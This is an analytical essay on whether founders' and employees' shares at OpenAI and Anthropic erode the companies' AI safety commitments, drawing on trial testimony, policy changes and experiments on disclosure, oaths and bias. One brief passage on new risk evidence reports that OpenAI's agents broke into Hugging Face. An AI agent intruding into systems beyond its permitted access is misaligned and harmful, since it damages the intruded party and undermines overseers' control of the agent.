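*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors an international slowdown. The model's median estimate is that the 42-day wait delays the arrival of dangerous AI by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the wait. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working on other things while one training run waits, and can apply what they learn to the run when it starts.

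The same group expects more from a less prominent measure that Amodei announced in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The group estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that automates nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait repeats with every new model, whereas the training delay happens once. The estimates come from the group's own model of a process nobody has yet observed, so the comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the exact numbers.

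The November delay went beyond anything Anthropic's written policy required, and it came after a year in which the company had loosened its promise to pause. But the company's leaders chose the delay, and they can reverse it without breaking a rule. Anthropic had not replaced version 3.4 of the policy by December 2, so unless one of the conditions about rivals applies, the next delay will again depend on what those leaders decide at the time.

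## Explanations other than equity

As OpenAI and Anthropic shares rose in value, both companies also faced stronger rivals, spent more, learned more about what their models could do, and lost some of their most safety-minded staff. Any of these changes could have altered a safety commitment even if nobody had owned shares. Several explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when commitments would weaken and who would want to weaken them.

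| Explanation | When commitments should weaken | Who should favor weakening them |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | When a requirement threatens the share price | Mostly people who own shares |
| Competition | When rivals are close or ahead | Anyone who wants the company to win, with or without shares |
| Need for capital | When the company is raising money | Leaders of any company that spends more than it earns |
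| New evidence about risk | After tests show that a rule does little good (other evidence should make rules stricter) | People outside the company too |
| Desire for influence | When a rule limits what the leaders can do | Leaders, even those without shares |
| Selection | After committed people leave or many newcomers arrive | Those who remain, though none of them has changed their mind |

### Competition between companies

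Both companies' safety policies now have looser requirements when a rival has weak safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that, under competitive pressure, OpenAI's launches of products such as GPT-4o and o1 strained its research and safety teams, and that many employees thought o1 was not ready when it came out in September 2024. According to the article, Altman pushed for the launch anyway to improve OpenAI's reputation as a leader in AI. This account of his motive comes from other people, but a person can want to be seen as ahead of rivals without owning any shares.

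Competition is hard to separate from equity because a rival that takes customers also lowers the share price. An agreement among the companies to slow down together would help separate the two, since it would reduce competitive pressure without changing anyone's shareholdings. If leaders then kept their safety rules more faithfully, competition would be the better explanation. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Altman thought the leading companies might be close to announcing such a pact.

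Competition can't explain everything, however, because Anthropic delayed its next training run in November without waiting for its rivals.

### The need for outside capital

OpenAI's leaders say they gave up a purely nonprofit structure because they needed the money. Altman testified in the Musk trial that the founders realized this in 2017, when their software beat the best players of the video game Dota 2 and they saw how much more computing power they would need. OpenAI's own history of the period, as Euronews (2026) summarizes it, put the cost at "billions of dollars per year".

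Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion, Altman answered, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit". Given these figures, he was probably right that donations could not have paid for OpenAI's plans.

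But the need for capital doesn't explain how OpenAI divided the shares. Investors expect a return on their money, whereas Brockman invested none and has a stake worth nearly $30 billion. A company may have to offer shares to recruit good people, but that doesn't determine how many each person should get. OpenAI also needed so much money only because it intended to be among the first to build AGI, so the capital explanation depends on the argument that someone worse would otherwise lead.

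The explanation best fits changes that investors care about, such as the capped returns of 2019 and the removal of the cap in 2025. It explains less about the content of safety tests, except that a company with enormous computing bills can less easily afford to hold back a finished model.

### New evidence about risk

If companies changed their commitments because they had learned something, they should have tightened some of them, and in the summer and fall of 2026 they did. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work.

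The founders' stakes were larger than ever, so a theory based only on equity would have predicted less caution. A defender of that theory could reply that caution was good for the share price because the break-ins had alarmed customers and governments.

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 is harder to interpret. He told Fortune in September that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. But the *New York Times* had reported in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was leaning toward waiting until 2027. According to Ma, a top consideration then was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled.

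Safety may have settled the decision to postpone the listing, but it can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI was already considering a delay. Postponement is also a smaller sacrifice for Altman than for colleagues who are waiting to sell shares. A decision that cost OpenAI revenue would be a better test of his priorities. Dina reports that he told *Vanity Fair* the company was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) describes his view that safety must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

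### Influence, and a chief executive without shares

Altman led OpenAI while it removed the profit cap, loosened its safety policy and published principles that left out its promise to help a safer rival. He has no direct equity in the company, so something other than its share price must be able to cause such changes.

Altman's own statements suggest a wish for influence. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that he already had "enough money" and that other, "selfish" benefits motivated him. When *Vanity Fair* asked in 2026 whether he did the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true". He called the job the most interesting and impactful in the world and said he wanted to leave a mark.

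During the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it affect your political goals?" Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. After the board fired him in 2023, he agreed to return only if the old board left and a new one would work with him. A leader who believes he is the right person for the job could want all this for unselfish reasons, but he would still have a motive to resist rules that limit him.

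Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most serious testimony about a safety rule. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new GPT model could skip the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said, "No." Peters (2026) adds in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, a report for The Verge, that she checked with Jason Kwon, then a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She sent the model through the board anyway.

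Molo named Murati and three other witnesses who had said that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, Newsday reported. He did not explain in that reply what had happened with the model. His lawyers later filed a brief that called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

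Murati's account is credible because she was under oath and described checking the story at the time. But she runs a competing company, and a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon could have produced the same mismatch. However, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023. If her account is right, a leader without direct shares tried to skip a safety step, and a colleague prevented it by checking his story.

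Altman is an imperfect example of a leader with no financial interest, because he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists several, including the chip maker Cerebras, the payments company Stripe and the fusion energy company Helion. A document shown to jurors put his Helion stake at $1.7 billion, according to World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk, defends for-profit push*. If a setback at OpenAI cut Helion's value by 10%, he would lose $170 million, much less than Brockman would lose from a similar fall in OpenAI's own value. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had stepped aside from transactions as appropriate.

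Altman could also have expected shares later. In 2024, news reports said he might receive 7% of the restructured OpenAI, but he denied them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). He received no shares in the 2025 restructuring.

### Who leaves and who stays

A company's average commitment to safety can fall although nobody in it has changed their mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees put safety first. In one year a fifth of them leave, along with a twentieth of everyone else, and 905 people remain. The company then hires 1,095 people to reach a staff of 2,000, and 15% of the newcomers put safety first. The share of employees who put safety first is now

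(240 + 164) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 20%

compared with 30% a year earlier. The departures alone would have lowered it only to about 27%, so in a company that grows this fast, hiring matters more than the resignations that make the news.

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Other safety-minded employees, including Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned the same month, and Fortune (2024) reported that she had suggested OpenAI was sowing division among its ethics, safety and governance teams. OpenAI weakened its safety policy in April 2025, as we would expect under the selection explanation, in which safety-minded staff leave and those who remain care less about safety. But by then OpenAI also faced stronger competition.

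Equity can itself cause selection. Employees who care a lot about money have more reason to stay until their shares vest, while those who care less are more willing to resign over a principle. After several years, more of the company's employees are people who care a lot about money, even if owning shares has not changed anyone's beliefs.

#### Shares in return for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used equity to discourage former employees from speaking out, since they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. According to Vox's original report, which Willison quotes, even acknowledging the agreement would have violated it, and the shares at risk were "likely worth millions of dollars".

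After Vox published the terms, Altman apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Kwon told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Vox then obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives, and Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that he had known. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the terms, but executives sign many documents without studying them.

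The non-disparagement agreements make the selection explanation harder to check. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a count of former employees, found only seven people who had publicly said the terms did not bind them. The others may have stayed silent because they had no complaints or because they wanted to keep their shares.

#### Two people who put shares at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the agreement, and later estimated that the shares he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. A month after he left, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel them.

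Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, four months after joining and two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could in theory have profited from damage to Anthropic, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

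Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. His account therefore suggests that the danger is competition more than personal greed.

Both men show that a large financial stake does not always determine what a person does. Giving up money is good evidence that they were sincere, though it does not make their forecasts right. They are only two people, and colleagues who shared their worries but stayed and kept their shares are much less visible.

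### How a company can act against its employees' wishes

A company might take risks that most of its employees would reject, without anyone planning it. Managers who hire for fit may pass over applicants who seem likely to object, and the most worried researchers may never apply. The company then has few people who would refuse to work on a risky launch, and each knows that if they refused alone, they would lose their job without stopping the launch.

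Restricting information can have a similar effect. If only a small team knows about a dangerous test result, everyone else can work on the launch in good conscience. Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets it share its unredacted risk reports with as few as 200 employees, about 4% of its staff. A company has good security reasons to restrict such reports, but fewer people can then object to what is in them.

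The directors of an ordinary company also owe a fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Suppose an early launch has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything, while waiting has a 3% chance of bankrupting the company. Either outcome would wipe out the shareholders' investment, so a director who considered only that loss would launch, while employees who also care about everyone else would wait.

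The duty is less of a problem at these two companies than at most, because their directors also have legal duties to a public mission. But managers below the board still have sales targets and are not bound by those legal duties.

The argument describes what could happen, and it is easy to stretch to fit contrary evidence. If a study found no bias in a company's written hiring rules, a critic could always suggest that the bias worked through something less visible. A simpler possibility is that many employees have no strong opinion about the long-term dangers of AI, or agree with their leaders that the company has to stay ahead. Anonymous surveys could help test the argument, because if it is right, employees would privately oppose launches they had worked on.

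### Four signs of equity-driven drift

If equity is weakening commitments, the changes should mostly benefit shareholders and cluster around share sales. They should be larger among people who own shares than among comparable people who don't, and people should come up with the reasons for them afterward. Competition could also produce changes that benefit shareholders and after-the-fact reasons, so clustering around share sales and the difference between owners and non-owners are better evidence that equity is the cause.

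Of the 14 main changes at the two companies from 2018 to 2026, four made commitments stronger, three made them weaker, five did both, and two are unclear. That record is fairly even, but a simple count gives a six-week delay the same weight as the end of an unconditional promise to pause. The changes look more one-sided when sorted by what they affect. The companies mostly loosened rules that could hold back a model and added duties to report or accept outside review, which seldom delay anything. Anthropic's new danger thresholds and its November delay are exceptions. Outsiders can check the direction of the changes fairly well because the policies are public, though internal exceptions to them may not be.

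**Timing.** The most suggestive case is OpenAI's removal of its profit cap on October 28, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees sold shares that month at a valuation of $500 billion. But the deal was public almost four weeks before OpenAI removed the cap, so sellers gained from the removal only if buyers already expected it. Twelve days after a funding round, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The round raised the value of its leaders' shares but was not a sale by them.

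Coincidences like these are common. If a company has two share sales or funding rounds a year, and a change counts as close when it falls within 30 days of one, then

share of the year that counts as close = (2 × 60) ÷ 365 ≈ 33%

and about five of the 14 changes would qualify by chance. Private companies also don't have to announce every sale, so outsiders can't count them reliably.

Anthropic's lock-up offers a cleaner test because the prospectus set the dates in advance. If equity causes drift, Anthropic should be more likely to loosen a requirement or withhold bad news just before insiders can sell, starting with the share releases between December 15 and February 2. The training delay could end in January, during that period, so a return to training would be weak evidence by itself.

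A simple comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic does not support the equity explanation. OpenAI, whose chief executive has no direct shares, strengthened its commitments once and weakened them twice. Anthropic, whose chief executive had about $20 billion in shares at the offer price, strengthened them three times and weakened them once. But two companies are far too few for a reliable comparison, and OpenAI's president has a larger stake than any Anthropic founder.

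METR, which has no stake in Anthropic, is a closer comparison. It was more inclined than the company to think that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. We would expect this difference if a financial stake influenced the company's judgment, but Anthropic soon changed its position.

The best comparison would be between employees who do the same job but hold equity worth different amounts. Two engineers who joined a few months apart, before and after a steep rise in the share price, can have very different amounts at stake. If engineers with more at stake were consistently more willing to approve launches, that would be strong evidence that equity affects their decisions. Only the companies have the data to check this.

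**Reasons produced afterward.** Dated documents can show whether a reason existed before a decision. OpenAI's need for capital passes this test because its founders discussed it in 2017, two years before they created the for-profit arm. The safety reason Altman gave for not listing in 2026 passes only partly, because OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay when stock investors were nervous.

A reason that existed before a decision may still not be the one that mattered. Anthropic cited an existing RAND report as partial support for its February 2026 revision, but outsiders can't tell how much the report influenced the decision. They usually see private records only when a lawsuit makes them public, as happened with Brockman's journal nine years after he wrote the entry about reaching $1 billion.

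## Safeguards that rely on the individual: disclosure, oaths, codes and training

Companies usually respond to conflicts of interest with inexpensive remedies. Leaders disclose what they own, take an oath, write a code of conduct or send their staff to training. The person making the decision still owns the same shares, so these remedies work only if that person, or the people who listen to them, can correct for the influence of those shares.

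### Disclosing a conflict

Disclosure is supposed to protect listeners by telling them about an adviser's stake, so that they trust the advice less. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. It protects listeners only if it doesn't make the advice worse and they discount the advice by about the right amount.

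Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions with 147 students and six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while listeners saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Listeners earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Some advisers earned more when the listener was accurate. Others earned up to $5.50 if the listener guessed too high, and in some of these cases listeners saw a note under the advice disclosing this. Every adviser also gave the experimenter a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy.

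| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice to the listener | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 higher than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested values $7.10 higher. Listeners allowed for only part of this increase. Disclosure widened the gap between the advice and the listeners' estimates by about $2.50, but the advice itself rose by $4. Listeners earned less after disclosure and advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither practice nor learning the true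 value of earlier jars helped the listeners.

In a dissertation with the same title, Cain points out a weakness in this experiment. Most students underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them toward the true value. After disclosure their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error grew.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used local houses, whose prices participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same listener for four rounds, and those who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict about $255,000.

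Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, give two reasons why advisers gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel free to mislead because they have warned the listener, a form of moral licensing. An executive who has published her holdings could likewise feel free to mislead people who still trust what she says.

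People find it hard to ignore a number they have been given. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted to push their answers up or down. The students' answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

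Disclosure can even make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people could trust advice less after the adviser disclosed a personal interest in it and still feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy that interest. An engineer who knows how much her manager's shares are worth may similarly find it harder to argue for a delay.

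### Conflicts that people can refuse

The advisers in those experiments could not get rid of their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) examined whether disclosure would work better if advisers could. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and listeners, who could see only a small part of the grid, had to estimate the number.

When advisers had no choice, they behaved as they had with the coins. Two-thirds of those who had to disclose their conflict gave advice too high for the listener to win a reward by following it, compared with one-third of those who did not have to disclose it.

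In the next experiment, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the listener was accurate and earning $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high. 63% of advisers chose the $10 option, a conflict of interest, when the listener would not find out, and 33% did when the listener would. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni, produced the same pattern at lower rates, 39% and 16%. About 24% accepted the conflict when disclosure was voluntary, and every adviser who refused the conflict chose to tell the listener.

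Disclosure did not improve the advice of people who kept the conflict. In the third experiment, they overstated the number by an average of 144 dots without disclosure and 146 with it. Advisers who refused the conflict were accurate to within a dot on average. The average exaggeration therefore depended almost entirely on how many people accepted the conflict:

average exaggeration = share who accept the conflict × their exaggeration

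Without disclosure this is 0.39 × 144, or about 56 dots, and with mandatory disclosure it is 0.16 × 146, or about 23.

This explains why the two sets of results agree. Disclosure gives people a reason to drop a conflict, which protects listeners only if the adviser can drop it and is willing to. Many advisers were willing, even though those who refused the conflict in the second experiment earned less on average than those who accepted it ($1.79 against $3.33). But they gave up only a few dollars, and refusing billions might be harder.

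When the prospectus listed their holdings, Anthropic's founders were more like the advisers without a choice. They had acquired nearly all of those shares before the law required them to publish anything, and the lock-up limits how fast they can sell. They can still give shares away, but the listing rules don't require them to.

A prospectus also informs investors rather than the people an unsafe model could harm. Buyers of Anthropic's shares gain when the price rises, as the founders do, so a large founder stake may reassure them that the founders will work hard on their behalf. The same stake is a conflict of interest for a hospital patient whom a criminal might harm with the help of a badly tested model. Unlike an investor, the patient cannot avoid the risk by declining to buy the shares.

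Disclosure would come closer to the version that worked in Sah and Loewenstein's research if each safety report listed the financial holdings of the people who approved it. A manager who knew that her $10 million stake would appear beside her signature might ask someone else to sign. This would work only if the company let her step aside.

### Why sincere advisers are harder to discount

Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and some have found that it helps listeners even when advisers can't avoid the conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, an adviser with a stake often believes what she says, so a listener who looks for signs of lying will find none and may conclude that the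 stake has had no effect.

The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Disclosure reminded them of whichever norm applied. If this holds for AI companies, publishing employees' holdings would help most where staff already see caution as part of their job, and might do harm where they see supporting the share price as part of it.

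Advisers may also behave well to protect their reputations. In the experiment in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, this concern restrained advisers who depended on clients for business, but only when they did not have to disclose their conflicts of interest. A later review, Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), argues that policy should aim to resolve conflicts instead of only revealing them.

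### Honesty oaths

An oath is meant to change the behavior of the person who takes it. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions two business examples, the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath. Two influential experiments tested similar ideas, one using an honesty statement at the top of a form and the other using the Ten Commandments, but their results failed to replicate.

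A much larger experiment has since found that some oaths do work. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. One group took no oath. The 22 groups averaged about 980 people, far more than in most experiments on honesty.

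Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best wording cut tax evasion by nearly half. If none of the oaths had worked, chance alone would have made about one look effective at the usual threshold, so ten is strong evidence that some did. The other 11 had no clear effect, although the researchers had picked all 21 as promising. Zickfeld and colleagues report that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though the experts did somewhat better. A company that writes its own oath should therefore not assume that it works without testing it.

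The participants took the oath shortly before they had a chance to cheat, so the result does not show how long the effect lasts. A banker may take an oath once and then work for decades. Repeating the oath before each decision might help, but it could also become a formality.

The participants also knew when they were cheating, because they could compare the income they had earned with the income they reported. An oath can make such people hesitate, but a motivated reasoner who has persuaded herself that a model is safe can swear to it in good faith. An oath would be harder to take lightly if it covered specific acts, such as "I have read the full report on every test this model failed". A manager who swore this would know whether it was true, and the company's records might show it.

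Unlike the oaths in the experiment, the Dutch Banker's Oath is also an enforceable code, because bankers who break the rules attached to it can face disciplinary proceedings.

### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct seems to do little on its own. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. Having a code made little detectable difference, but strong enforcement was associated with fewer unethical decisions.

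The second result is tentative. According to *Good apples in good barrels*, it rests on a limited number of studies, and conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, enforcement has less effect on less conscientious people, who are the most likely to need it. Companies that enforce their codes may also have more honest managers, who would set a good example even without a code.

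Weak enforcement could be worse than none, as a weak fine was in Tenbrunsel and Messick's pollution task. If a company announces penalties for skipping safety tests, they therefore need to be large enough and likely enough to matter to someone with $10 million in shares.

An AI company's safety policy is a kind of code, but the company's leaders can rewrite it when they find it inconvenient, unlike a cashier, who can't change the rule against taking money from the till. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, for example, nobody broke a rule that anyone could enforce.

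Enforcement against leaders can also depend on a single colleague, as in the situation Mira Murati described in her testimony about OpenAI's safety board. Most research on codes concerns employees whose managers can discipline them, so it offers little guidance on holding a chief executive to a code.

### Warnings and training

Ethics training often explains how judgment goes wrong and asks people to watch for it. This has mostly failed for bias that comes from taking a side. When Babcock and colleagues told players in the motorcycle lawsuit about the bias, the players expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

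Reminders to be neutral have done no better. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a case. Within 40 minutes, students predicted a better result for their own side than their opponents did. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that predicting an outcome calls for more neutrality than arguing a case.

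Training looks more promising when people have no side to defend. A single training session reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, among most of one European country's national risk analysts. But government analysts don't normally earn more for one forecast than another.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues found that having people spend a few minutes writing down the weaknesses of their own case was an effective remedy. It helped more pairs of students in the motorcycle lawsuit to settle and cut legal costs by about half. The two students in a pair still often made very different guesses about the judge's award, but the motorcyclist's guess was no longer consistently higher, so their errors no longer favored their own sides.

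Listing weaknesses acts directly on the way motivated reasoning works. The manager who dismissed two of her four worrying test reports, and kept all four reassuring ones, thought the model 80% likely to be safe instead of 50%. If she had to write out the strongest point in each worrying report and found that one of her dismissals was unfair, she would reach

odds of safe to unsafe = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 2 to 1

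or about 67%. If she restored both, she would be back at 50%.

The original result may overstate the list's effect. The instructions also told students that the two sides' answers typically differed by $20,000, so some students may simply have adjusted their numbers. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, removed a sentence they thought might be too suggestive and repeated the exercise with 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side or the other. Listing weaknesses still reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the judge's award, but not in what they considered a fair settlement.

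The student will eventually learn whether a prediction was right, but a view of what is fair has no right answer. A safety decision involves both kinds of judgment. A list of weaknesses might improve a manager's estimate of how often a model will help someone break into a computer, but not her view of how often is too often. She would need to set that limit before she saw the results, preferably with people who had no stake in the answer.

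Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a real case due to go to trial and to estimate their chance of reaching it. Asking lawyers to name reasons they might fall short did not make their estimates more accurate. The researchers suggested that lawyers may resist such remedies because of "a more profound investment in the outcome of real-life cases".

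This failure is more relevant to AI companies than the success with students, because founders and employees are also heavily invested in the outcome. However, a lawyer may already know her case's weaknesses after months of preparation, so writing them down would add little. A manager who has only read a summary of the test results has more to learn from the exercise. The effect probably doesn't last, because it depends on looking at particular evidence before a particular decision, so the manager would have to make a new list for each release.

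### A leader's promise that safety comes first

Altman's promise to let OpenAI's share price fall and Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure are closest to oaths, but both leaders made them in general terms and well before the decisions they cover. Participants who cheated in the oath experiment did so soon after swearing, by misreporting an amount they knew. A leader can break his promise without noticing, by judging a model safe enough when someone without a stake would have disagreed. Such a promise would therefore probably achieve less than the experiment's 4.5 to 8.5 points.

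The promises are public, so openly breaking one would be embarrassing. If Amodei released a model after Anthropic's own tests had found it too dangerous, critics would quickly quote his promise back to him. The promise does much less to stop him from interpreting ambiguous test results generously, because nobody could easily show that he had broken it.

Leaders who have warned shareholders that safety may cost them money might feel freer to disappoint them when safety requires it, though no one has tested this. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest similarly seemed to feel freer to act against the listener's interests. This is a reason to put such warnings in a prospectus, but only a real and costly safety decision would show whether they help.

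A leader could strengthen the promise with little effort. Before testing begins, he could publish the results that would lead him to delay the model, so that outsiders could check whether he kept his word. After testing, he could write and publish the best case against releasing it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would use the only method discussed here that has reduced bias from taking a side, though it has worked with students and not with practicing lawyers. If a result then fell just short of the published standard, he would still have to decide whether it was close enough, with the same interest in saying yes.

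## Safeguards that change what leaders own

A company can also reduce a conflict of interest by changing what its leaders own or how it pays them. The table shows who would lose money if a safety decision lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%. The example is a founder with 240 million shares, worth $19.92 billion at the offer price of $83, and it leaves out taxes and the effect of large sales on the price.

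| Arrangement | Founder loses | Charity loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $1.99 billion | Nothing |
| Puts them in a blind trust that hasn't sold any | $1.99 billion | Nothing |
| Sells half and buys other assets | $1.00 billion | Nothing |
| Gives 80% to a foundation that keeps the shares | $0.40 billion | $1.59 billion |
| Gives 80% to a foundation that sells them | $0.40 billion | Nothing |
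| Promises a foundation any value above $1 billion | Nothing | $1.99 billion |
| Sells everything | Nothing | Nothing |

### Doctors who owned scanners

Good evidence on ownership comes from American medicine, where some doctors profit when they send patients for scans. GAO's *Medicare* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, tracked doctors who bought or leased a scanner in 2009 or joined a practice that already had one. Their average number of MRI referrals rose from 25.1 in 2008 to 42.0 in 2010, while referrals fell among doctors whose situation had not changed. The auditors estimated that doctors with a financial interest made about 400,000 extra referrals for scans in 2010, which cost the public insurer Medicare $109 million.

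The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes a study by Laurence Baker with a similar result. After orthopedists began billing for MRI, scans within 30 days of a first visit rose from 74 to 103 per 1,000 visits.

Money may not explain the whole increase. A scanner down the hall makes scans more convenient, and a practice may buy one because it expects its patients to need more scans. These studies followed doctors who gained a stake, so they don't show whether judgment recovers when someone gives one up.

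American law already restricts such referrals. *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* describes how a ban that began with clinical laboratories in 1992 spread to other services in 1998. But the law generally exempts services within a doctor's own office or group practice, as GAO noted in the 1990s. Jean Mitchell also found in California insurance claims from 2004 that 61% of the self-referring providers who billed for MRI did not own the scanner, but had leases or per-scan payment deals, some of which may have been illegal.

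If an AI company banned its safety staff from owning its shares, they could still have a financial stake in its success. The company could pay them a cash bonus that follows the share price, or they could own shares in a supplier or be married to a colleague with a large holding. An effective ban would therefore have to cover any pay or household asset whose value depends heavily on the company.

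### Should risk evaluators get cash?

A ban would be easiest to apply to risk evaluators, the employees who test models and report how dangerous they are. Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay them in cash. He argued that evaluators paid in shares risk losing a great deal of money if they raise the alarm.

The strongest objection is that a warning is more credible when it costs the person who gives it. Colleagues may also see an evaluator in the same position as one of their own and listen to her more readily. One participant in the debate raised this objection but still favored cash. Another replied that if a company's response to a danger depends on how much the warning cost the evaluator, its risk management is broken. The first agreed but did not expect AI companies to manage risk well enough to avoid this.

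The following figures are invented to illustrate the possible effects of each kind of pay. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and evaluators who own shares raise fewer alarms of every kind.

| | Evaluators own shares | Evaluators get cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 87% | 51% |
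| Chance of danger after no warning | 4.3% | 0.6% |

The objection is right that a warning is more convincing from an evaluator who owns shares, but that evaluator's silence is also less reassuring. Companies usually release models after nobody has objected, so the last row matters more than the one above it. This result holds only if owning shares suppresses true warnings. If it prevented only false alarms, evaluators should own shares.

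How an evaluator's shares affect her credibility also depends on the audience. She may persuade colleagues by telling them that a delay will hurt her shares as well. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many already suspect that talk of catastrophe is advertising, so they have more reason to trust someone with nothing to gain either way.

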